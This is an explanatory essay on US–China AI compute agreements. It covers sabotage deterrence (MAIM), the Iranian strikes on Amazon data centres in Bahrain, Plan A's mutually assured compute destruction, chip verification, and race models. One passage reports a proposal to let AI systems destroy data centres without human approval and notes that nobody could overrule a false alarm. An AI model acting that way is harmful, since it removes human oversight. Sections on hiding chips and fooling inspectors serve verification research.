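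Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect opinion to change as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that superintelligence would tempt states to attack whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. This argument supports the prediction that states will consider sabotage. To support the recommendation that states prepare for it, Hendrycks and Khoja would also have to show that such preparation prevents more wars than it starts.

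### Would the leader give way?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, make what may be the most damaging criticism of MAIM. A state loses its project whether it abandons it or suffers sabotage, so it may as well try. Suppose the project costs 1 unit and success is worth 20. If losing the project is the only penalty, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 95% chance of success. If successful sabotage also brought other losses worth 5, such as sanctions or damage to the wider economy, this threshold would fall to 76%.

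Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop the project. A state that fears sabotage may choose less alarming research methods, or spend money on protection instead of AI. If it hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn something about its intentions. They may also have less time to act, because an attack becomes harder as the protection improves.

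Sabotage may also fail to delay a determined state for long. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models physical attacks on compute and estimates a delay of roughly one to five years, or at most three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. Even destroying 90% of a country's compute has little effect, because the country adds so much new compute each year. Suppose its stock grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with the recent pace of global chip sales, and its suppliers keep to their planned output. The country would then regain its old level in about eight months, and after two years it would have 86% of the compute it would have had without the attack.

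Attacks on chip production delay a rival longer than attacks on data centres, but they work best years before superintelligence, when governments have the least evidence that an attack is necessary. Repeatedly attacking new data centres would also lengthen the delay, but it would mean a continuing war. The model assumes that the victim keeps paying for its planned expansion. After an attack, private investors might well refuse, though a frightened government could pay instead.

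A limited attack could also speed up the project it was meant to stop, because the attacked country's government could take over the surviving chips and give them to its best laboratory. Suppose that laboratory has a quarter of the country's compute and an attack destroys half the total. If the government gives the laboratory nine-tenths of what remains, the laboratory will have 45% of the original total, up from 25%.

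MAIM is also less mutual than its name suggests. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes a pre-emptive Chinese strike as almost infeasible, because China would have to destroy far more sites with armed forces that are less able to fight overseas. An attack on American chip supplies would also hurt China, which depends on some of the same suppliers. Cyberattacks might be a more realistic threat, but the paper's model does not cover them. On this evidence, MAIM would protect the United States from a Chinese project better than it would protect China from an American one, so China could not safely accept it as a substitute for parity.

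Wildeford and Delaney also describe a strategy in which the United States resists sabotage by protecting its data centres, hiding its progress and threatening massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines. Delaney says the choice between resisting sabotage and making it easier depends on the harm a nuclear war would do, the chance of making superintelligence safe without a long delay, and the value of a future that the United States shares with China. Two governments could therefore agree that sabotage was likely but disagree about which to choose.

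### The strikes on Amazon in Bahrain

War in the Gulf has tested the idea that data centres are vulnerable. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates were among the first targets. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in late July.

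Iranian missiles hit Amazon sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed the company's central data infrastructure there with several cruise missiles. *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026) reported the claim for CNBC, which could not verify it. In September, Press TV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026) described the damage in Bahrain and the UAE as beyond repair. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state and has an interest in making the attacks look successful, but months without service are a serious loss even if the damage can be repaired.

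The strikes show that a country much weaker than the United States can put American-owned data centres out of service for months. They are much weaker evidence about deterrence, since Iran was not trying to stop an AI project. The Guards said the July attack was a response to American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power station, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes*, 2026). Just Security describes the wider campaign as pressure for a ceasefire. Iran was also already at war and attacked sites in a smaller neighbouring country. Striking the American mainland in peacetime would be a far harder decision for China.

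The Gulf war offers some evidence about how builders respond to threats. The Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a large AI data centre campus in the Emirates, but satellite images suggested construction continued. In July the United States lifted its restrictions on selling advanced chips to the Emirates. Just Security estimates that a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment, and a modest insurance premium would make an Emirati data centre less profitable than an American one. The threat therefore raised costs without stopping the work, much as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect. But a government that believed superintelligence would decide its future would probably tolerate higher costs than a company.

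### Plan A and mutually assured compute destruction

A treaty could make data centres vulnerable by design. The best-known proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as part of the scenario *AI 2040*. The group recommends the plan but gives it or something similar only a 5–20% chance of happening. The United States and China would ban runaway advances driven by automated AI research, which would delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. They would track all AI chips except a small share that might stay hidden, and move them to data centres that both sides could audit. Laboratories would publish their research, so other companies and countries could catch up, which gives China a reason to sign because it is behind. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would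 gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability, then pause in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human minds, to work on safety. Total compute would keep growing throughout, so Plan A is not an absolute cap.

This growth would make a collapse of the agreement dangerous. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, uses the AI Futures Project's figures to estimate that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make a runaway advance about five times as fast. An advance that would have taken a year without the agreement would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

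Plan A therefore includes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's new chips and expects to lose its own in return. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes two methods in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New chips could require regular codes from the rival government, which could shut them down by withholding the codes. The two countries could also build their new data centres abroad, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could seize or destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. Kokotajlo would use both methods, partly because governments may distrust a purely technical one.

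Davidson's main worry is that neither government would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy American compute and lose its own, or do nothing and keep its economy running. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear powers from attacking first, but here it could deter China from punishing a violation. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the United States from quickly rebuilding. By the 2030s, that could mean destroying most of both countries' physical economies. Davidson points out that Nvidia's lobbying was enough to persuade Washington to lift export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

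Kokotajlo wants sabotage to badly hurt the government that resorts to it, because otherwise governments might threaten each other's compute over tariffs. They would accept that harm only to prevent something worse, such as losing all power to a rival's superintelligence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he accepts that a state might call its rivals' bluff if the danger seemed moderate. He thinks this would still be better than today's race, because everyone would have had several extra years to study the risks.

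The threat is less credible when experts disagree about the danger. In a discussion of the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author compared the plan with nuclear warning systems. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other would see one. Evidence of a dangerous AI advance would come from a panel of experts who often disagree. Missile warnings can also be false, as Petrov's was in 1983, but everyone finds out within the hour whether missiles have landed, while experts could argue for months about whether a training method was safe.

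Kokotajlo agrees that bad judgement by regulators is the plan's biggest danger. To guard against it, the plan calls for research activity to be published as it happens, so that scientists, foreign governments and rival companies can challenge a laboratory's claims. In one example from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. This frightens American regulators but not Chinese ones. The two presidents argue and bargain until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

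The critical essay objects that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling such a dispute, and asks whether it amounts to a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the plan's authors replied that the team left the rules loose on purpose and would welcome a better procedure, and that even loose rules would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but a government deciding whether to sign would want to know what could trigger the destruction of much of its economy.

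The critic also worries that one side might gain by triggering destruction. Suppose the two economies are equal in size, and losing advanced compute would shrink the American economy by 20% and the Chinese economy by 10%. China's economy would end up an eighth larger than America's. A government that cared only about absolute gains would not trigger the destruction, but one that cared enough about its relative standing might. Kokotajlo's general answer is that a government would destroy compute only as a last resort because it would lose so much itself. This is less convincing here because the country that would gain in relative standing would also lose less. Negotiators could balance the losses by exposing more of one country's compute than the other's, but they would have to adjust the terms as each economy changed.

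If governments compare compute instead of economic output, the United States would have the stronger incentive to bring about mutual destruction. Plan A lets countries keep stored chips that their rival cannot destroy, in roughly the proportions they held before the agreement. According to Forethought, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, but their shares of the stored chips would be 80% and 8%. Mutual destruction would therefore increase the American advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1. This would make China more reluctant to punish an American violation, and an American government that regretted giving up its lead might welcome mutual destruction as a chance to restore it.

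Davidson suggests that, as the amount of compute grows, governments could let highly reliable AI systems detect violations and destroy data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but nobody could then overrule a false alarm.

### Would a ceiling make the threat work better?

A ceiling on compute would make it clearer when the threat of sabotage applies. Governments can disagree about whether a training method is dangerous, but an undeclared data centre would break the agreement whatever its owner used it for, and neither side would need experts to judge that. The ceiling would not help either side detect dangerous research on permitted chips, so the two governments would still have to argue about that.

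The damage from sabotage would also last longer if a ceiling limited chip production. Suppose factories could replace only a fifth of the permitted stock each year. A state that lost 90% of its compute would then need four and a half years to replace it, instead of eight months. Davidson recommends a similar limit, a ban on new data centres and chip factories while software improves slowly. If the agreement failed, neither side would have a huge stock of new chips to race with. Kokotajlo finds the proposal reasonable but slightly prefers to let compute grow, because governments can destroy chips but cannot undo the discovery of an algorithm. Extra compute could also make it possible to use AI designs that are safer but less efficient.

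These benefits depend on a ceiling that covers civilian as well as military compute. If it covered only military compute, factories would keep making chips for civilian use, and an army that lost its data centres could move its models to commercial ones. Its rival would have to threaten the commercial sites too, which would put far more people at risk and make war more likely.

Concentrating compute in a few declared sites could tempt a state to attack first. Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately exposed data centres could invite seizure or sabotage during a crisis, or a hasty response to a false alarm. Unlike missile submarines, declared data centres are easy to find. But a state that lost its data centres could still fire missiles at its rival's or withhold the codes for the rival's chips, so an attacker would probably lose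 its declared compute too.

Hidden chips would upset this balance. Suppose each side declares one unit of compute and one of them hides another 0.2. Before any attack, the cheat leads by 1.2 to 1, which may not be decisive. If the two sides then destroy each other's declared compute, the cheat has 0.2 units left and its rival has none. Carrying out the threat meant to enforce the ceiling would therefore benefit the state that broke it, and that state might even want to provoke the attacks.

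A protected reserve like the one in Plan A would reduce this danger. If the leader stored ten units under seal and the rival stored one, 0.2 hidden units would matter little after the declared sites were gone. The leader could accept parity while the agreement held and recover its lead if the agreement failed. The rival would find this much less attractive than real parity, because any collapse would return it to about a tenth of the leader's strength, and the leader could cause one. Without a reserve, the leader would have to find the hidden chips before it could threaten them.

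## Can a limit on military compute be checked, and how much could be hidden?

Before inspectors can look for hidden chips, the two governments have to agree on which chips count. The Washington Naval Treaty could list each country's battleships by name, because only navies had them. But armed forces own some AI chips, rent others, and buy models that civilian companies have already trained, so a limit on military compute could easily miss most of the compute behind military AI.

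### Where military compute begins

McFaul and Bresnick examined thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. Units that sought American compute most often asked for the chips themselves. In May 2025, for instance, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, although American rules bar the sale of these chips to China. Inspectors could at least look for such chips on military premises.

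Other PLA requests would leave nothing for inspectors to find at military sites. In July 2024, one unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia's older V100 or A100 chips. Other units asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek, a civilian Chinese laboratory, to analyse flight paths, command groups of unmanned vehicles and practise cyberattacks. DeepSeek had already trained its models for commercial use, so the PLA would benefit from a large training run without owning any of the chips used for it.

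McFaul and Bresnick caution that public documents cannot show how much American compute the PLA uses. A list of its suppliers would not show this either. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* finds that the PLA buys from many companies outside the traditional defence industry, and that the United States has sanctioned very few of them.

The American armed forces also depend on commercial suppliers. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for advanced AI. These sums are a poor guide to the number of chips, since they also pay for storage, software and staff. In a war, the US and Chinese governments could take more commercial computing capacity. The US Defense Production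 Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of private ones, and China's 2010 mobilisation law allows the state to requisition civilian property.

Negotiators could limit the chips that armed forces own, the chips that nobody inspects, or all chips.

| What the cap covers | What inspectors have to establish | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Military-owned chips | How many chips the armed forces own | Rent chips, or let a civilian company own them |
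| Uninspected chips | That every chip outside a fixed allowance is at an open site | Hide chips before the count, or do military work at open sites |
| All chips | How many chips each country has | Hide chips, make them secretly, or get more work from each one |

A cap on military-owned chips would achieve almost nothing by itself, because armed forces could rent chips instead. If the American armed forces owned 100,000 H100-equivalents and rented another 900,000, they could accept a cap of 100,000 owned chips without losing any computing power. China could also rent, but it has a much smaller commercial stock to rent from, so it would have good reason to object to such a cap.

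A cap on uninspected chips would let each side's armed forces keep a limited number of chips at closed sites and open every other site to inspection. Inspectors would not have to enter military buildings. They would estimate the number of chips at closed sites by subtraction, which is sensitive to small errors. If factory records show that a country has 100 million chips and inspectors find 99 million at open sites, the other one million must be at closed sites. But if the factory records are wrong by just 1%, the closed sites might hold two million chips or none.

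A cap on all chips is the simplest limit to check, because inspectors don't need to know who uses a chip or why. But it would be by far the hardest to win domestic support for, because it would restrict every business that uses AI. A limit on military use alone would spare those businesses, but inspectors would then have to find out what commercial chips were being used for.

None of these caps would cover the small chips inside weapons very well, because few armies would let a rival open up their drones for inspection. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons face severe political obstacles.

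### From factory records to running code

Governments could do much of the checking with existing methods. What the chips are running is the hardest thing to verify.

| Step | What works now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declare stocks | Sales records and company accounts | Declarations from armed forces |
| Trace chips from the factory | Inspection of a small number of factories | Records of chips that smugglers have already moved |
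| Find undeclared sites | Satellite images and power data for large sites | Reliable ways to find small or buried sites |
| Inspect sites | Counting chips and checking how they connect | Chips that can securely prove where they are |
| Check what the chips run | Crude checks, such as a halt to all training | Monitoring that a state could not fool and that would protect secrets |

**Declaring stocks.** *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the Plan A scenario, in which companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their purchases first. Within a year, the two governments account for the stock of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, a threshold that would then be about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Analysts can compare each buyer's declaration with the seller's. This comparison matters because self-reporting does not remove the need for outside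 checks, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

**Tracing chips.** The UN brief also reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count most new chips before anyone could hide them. Some of the necessary regulation already exists. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes American rules from January 2026, part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. Chipmakers must verify who their customers are, certify that those customers can protect the chips from theft, and let an outside laboratory test the chips' performance.

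Chips are harder to trace once they have left the factory. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough for only 335 H100s at $40,000 each. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 290,000 H100-equivalents, so trade records like these capture very little of the smuggling. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to significantly undermine American export controls.

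Many smuggled chips are presumably in ordinary commercial use in China. Beijing could find and declare them if it wanted to, but the United States could not easily tell whether the declaration was complete.

Power use could reveal a large stock of hidden chips if they were kept in one place. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that, so 500,000 of them would need about 700 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. If a state spread the chips over a hundred sites, each would need only 7 megawatts, which would not look unusual for a factory. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so the same computing power will become easier to hide. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring compute, which would still work if a rival expelled inspectors.

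Inspectors could visit most AI chips, since about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that companies could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Inspectors would also need to know that nobody had moved the chips between visits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists automatic location tracking as one option. A chip could answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay in its replies would limit how far away it could be. But each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity. A state that extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, so this method probably needs chips with better protection against tampering.

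**Checking what the chips run.** Inspectors could tap the optical cables between chips, record some of the traffic, and repeat a sample of the work on computers they trust. If the results matched, the operator had probably run the declared program. The same program can produce slightly different results each time it runs, so inspectors would have to distinguish harmless variation from cheating. They would also have to account for all of each chip's working time, since an operator could claim the chips had repeated a calculation when they had been doing something else.

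Alexander expects suitable monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that later equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Until the technology is ready, Plan A would stop all new training and allow companies only to run existing models. This restriction is easier to check because chips usually have to exchange far more data to train a large model than to run one.

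Even inspectors who know everything about a program may not be able to tell whether its use is military. A port authority and a navy could use the same model to count ships in satellite photographs. Inspectors could ask who the customer was, but armed forces can buy through intermediaries. This is another reason a total for all chips is easier to verify than a total for military chips.

### What Plan A expects to find

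In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the scenario itself, each side is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. According to Hamamoto, sellers cannot trace about 1% of the compute they have sold, mostly because smugglers kept no records or because owners retired the chips. Satellite images reveal half of this untraced compute, and the governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who hands over the rest.

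A passage from Plan A's supplement on covert projects, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures assume that China starts a year before the agreement and diverts the compute competently, and that the United States enforces the agreement competently.

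The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so these estimates translate into the following numbers:

| Estimate | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's remainder | 1.5% | 3 million |
| The scenario's upper limit after one year | About 1% | 2 million |
| The supplement's 80% interval | 0.1–1.4% | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
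| The supplement's median | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| The secret project in one branch of the story | 0.25% | 500,000 |

Alexander concludes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at inspected sites. That does not follow from the supplement, because its figures are shares of the world's compute, not China's. If China still had about a tenth of the world's compute in 2029, hiding 0.75% of the world's compute would mean hiding 7.5% of its own, and the United States would have located only 92.5% of China's chips.

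The estimate of more than a decade depends mainly on the secret project having so little compute. In the branch with 500,000 hidden chips, open AI research uses about half of the 200 million declared chips, 200 times as many as the secret project has. Plan A would also slow the discovery of new algorithms, because open research would reach the secret project too. Plan A predicts that lie detectors and better monitoring will find any surviving project by 2040. Washington would have to rely on all of these assumptions at once, though none is absurd.

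A new type of algorithm could make the estimate wrong. One commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* assumes that a human brain performs about a quadrillion operations per second, somewhat fewer than an H100. If a secret project discovered an algorithm as efficient as the brain, 1.5 million H100s might run millions of human-level minds. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden breakthroughs that need much less compute than the leading models use have been rare, and that Plan A would not make them more common. The forecast is reasonable, but relying on it in a treaty is less reassuring, because one such breakthrough would be enough to undermine the limit.

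The AI Futures Project's researchers disagreed about secret projects while writing the scenario, and *Additional research for Plan A* says they remain quite uncertain. They worry more about an agreement that begins after AI has started to automate AI research, because a project using hidden chips would then start with much more capable models.

### MIRI's sixteen chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a stricter agreement. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared site and monitored. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is about 20 times MIRI's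 limit.

The two limits fit together fairly well. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the arithmetic developers commonly use for training, and might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen H100s would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. They would pass the monitoring threshold in less than three weeks but would need five years to reach the banned level.

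A cheat could try to link many small sites. Ten of them could reach the banned level in six months if the connections between them caused no delay. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that combining several detection methods would make such an operation very unlikely to stay secret. Alexander is reassured that the largest training run spread over many locations has so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. But if a leading model takes about 10²⁷ operations to train, 0.1% of that is 10²⁴, which is where MIRI's ban begins. The difficulty of long-distance training therefore protects Plan A better than it protects MIRI's much lower limit.

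Ordinary phones and computers are a less practical way to evade either agreement. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of all those in the world, and no government could gather that many in secret. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, the plan would tax the devices or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they could not train AI.

MIRI set its limit to prevent the training of dangerous new models, and it would do less to stop military use of finished ones. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. An army could run copies of a finished model at many small, unconnected sites, because the copies do not need to exchange much data. The PLA laboratory that asked for exactly sixteen H100s could have kept them all without inspection under this limit. An agreement to limit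 military compute would therefore also need to limit the total held at small sites.

### Deeper cuts make hidden chips more valuable

A state can hide chips before an agreement takes effect, so its hidden stock does not shrink when the two sides cut their declared stocks. The table shows the advantage that 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents would give one state if the two states split the declared total equally.

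| Declared total | Hidden chips as a share of that total | Cheat's compute compared with its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 0.25% | 1.005 to 1 |
| 20 million | 2.5% | 1.05 to 1 |
| 2 million | 25% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 200,000 | 250% | 6 to 1 |

The hidden chips would make little difference at the top of the table, but at the bottom they would give the side hiding them a lead almost as large as the current American one.

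How low a ceiling can safely go therefore depends on how many chips inspectors might miss. If they might miss *H* chips, and each state can tolerate a rival with up to *k* times its own compute, the ceiling for each state must be at least:

*H* / (*k* − 1)

If inspectors might miss 500,000 chips and each side can tolerate the other having 25% more chips (*k* = 1.25), the ceiling must be at least 2 million chips each. With Plan A's median of 1.5 million hidden chips, it must be at least 6 million, more than twice ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's present stock. Better inspection or an earlier agreement would allow deeper cuts. If a state could hide 0.75% of a world stock of 20 million chips instead of 200 million, it could hide 150,000, and the ceiling could safely fall to 600,000 each.

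These figures treat each side's declared chips as its whole strength. If the ceiling covered only military compute, a state that discovered the cheating could requisition civilian chips, but so could the cheating state.

Plan A deals with hidden chips by letting the declared stock grow. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, so 500,000 hidden ones would be less than a thousandth of 1%. An absolute cap rules this out because it stops the declared stock from growing. Alexander's estimate of more than a decade therefore does not automatically apply to an agreement that makes deep cuts, since a cheater would be competing against far less declared compute.

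In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, a commenter proposed destroying many existing chips and the factories that make them, so that restarting the race would take 10 to 20 years. One of Plan A's authors replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips would give a state little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give it a real one after such a shutdown. In that case, by 2040 the project might have made its algorithms ten to a hundred times as efficient and be only a few years from automating AI research.

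The commenter was less worried, partly because chips wear out, and guessed that they last five years. If a fifth of the surviving chips fail each year, a hidden stock of 500,000 falls to about 164,000 after five years and 54,000 after ten. The cheat could slow this decline by storing some chips as spares. Better algorithms could also more than make up for the losses, since a gain of 25% a year would keep the project's output constant and even the low estimate of recent progress is about 3.4-fold a year. Declared chips would benefit from better algorithms too, so wear would still reduce the cheat's advantage over its rival, but it would not necessarily stop the secret project from building something dangerous.

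Replacing the worn-out chips would risk detection, especially under a low ceiling. To keep 500,000 hidden chips working, a state would have to divert about 100,000 new ones in the first year. With a ceiling of 100 million chips per country, its factories would make 20 million legal replacements a year, and managers might pass off the missing 0.5% as defective. With a ceiling of one million, the factories would make only 200,000, and the diversion would equal half their legal output. A low ceiling therefore makes a hidden stock more valuable at first but harder to maintain. A state could avoid diverting chips by building a secret factory, but it would need rare and conspicuous equipment. Only one company, based in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips.

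The commenter also argued that a secret project would need visible industry to turn its results into military power. If it designed better drones or robots, somebody would have to manufacture them, and a new drone industry would stand out in a world that had given up most of its AI. Under Plan A, by contrast, a secret project with a better algorithm might take over some of the huge legal data centres and robot factories. The argument seems right for weapons that have to be manufactured, but cyberattacks are again an exception.

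Spies or whistleblowers might also expose hidden compute. The commenter estimated a chance of over 70% that espionage would expose a secret project. Inspectors with an independent 11% chance of success each year would have about the same chance over ten years. The UN brief recommends legal protection for whistleblowers, but a government seems unlikely to protect employees who expose its own cheating. Despite its size, the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely secret until a defection in 1989.

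### What inspectors learn besides the number of chips

An inspection strict enough to find hidden chips would also reveal a lot about the legal ones. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security to AI. He considers an agreement milder than a cap on compute, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring, but could train whatever they liked.

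To check a declaration, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. From this, they would also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how its best laboratories organise their research.

Summaries can reveal secrets too. Regular brief reports on total chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images, power data and job advertisements. It could also keep the data and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley therefore expects advances in AI to make inspection both more effective and more dangerous to the inspected country.

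Fear of spying can make an agreement harder to reach even as verification technology improves. A government worried about spying restricts what inspectors may see. Its rival becomes less sure that the government is complying and asks for more access, which increases the original fear. Opponents of the agreement in either country can cite any remaining doubt to demand stricter checks.

Military sites would be the most sensitive to inspect, because inspectors would learn exactly what to bomb. A closed allowance avoids this problem, but inspectors would still want to check its size, perhaps by metering the power entering each base. A sudden rise in power use could give a rival welcome warning that an army was preparing for an operation, so the army would be very reluctant to share the readings.

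Monitoring would also expose civilian users. The critical essay on *AI 2040* objects that Plan A's optical taps would let governments read almost everything people do with AI. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would come with a guarantee that nobody stored users' conversations, and another 100 million would have a weaker guarantee. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with much more private use. But a company doing classified work for its government could hardly accept taps that a foreign inspector might read, so the line between military and civilian compute matters here too.

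Daley mainly proposes what he calls filterability. Inspectors would learn whether a country had complied and as little else as possible, and the country could check what they had collected and kept. For example, a sealed device might report only that a site had stayed below its limit. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would withstand a determined state. It also could not control what intelligence agencies learned from other sources.

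Technology cannot determine how much doubt a government should accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not derive either number from their instruments. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Opponents of a complete ban also warned that a country could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions, and each side in the debate chose the assumptions that suited it.

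Negotiators over compute would face the same kind of argument about how many hidden chips inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly. An opponent of a limit could always describe a slightly smaller stock that inspectors would miss. Daley suggests that the two countries test inspection methods together before they fix their positions, and publish the range of uncertainty. Scientists from many countries did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades. For AI, Daley wants short, repeated exercises, which could begin unofficially with laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists.

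## Is parity safer than a lead when a rival may break out in secret?

Inspectors are unlikely to find every hidden chip, so a state that accepts a limit needs time to react if its rival cheats. That state's response window runs from the start of the rival's breakout to the point when the state can no longer restore its position. A lead seems to lengthen this window, because a cheating rival must first catch up. But a lead also gives the rival more to fear, and researchers who model AI races disagree about which effect is stronger.

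### Close rivals cut corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

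If two teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, a team values its own safe win at 1 and its rival's at 0.1. A leader that is 0.45 ahead then chooses a safety level of 0.5. To beat it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, and winning at that level is worth about 0.05. Letting the leader win is worth the same, since it gives the follower a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.1, so the follower has no reason to cut further. If the lead shrinks to 0.09, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 90%. At an exact tie, neither team takes any precautions.

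Parity of capability is therefore the most dangerous position in this race. Equal compute would narrow the gap in capability between the two sides, though it would not close it immediately.

Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of disaster of zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner emerges only if both are weak. Teams that know both capabilities take big risks whenever the two are close, which happens more often. Inspectors who count chips could add to the danger by showing two governments how close they are.

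*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies this result by adding luck. In its model the better performer usually wins, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably. In the paper's main example, full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a state ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, full knowledge is safer overall, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less hard.

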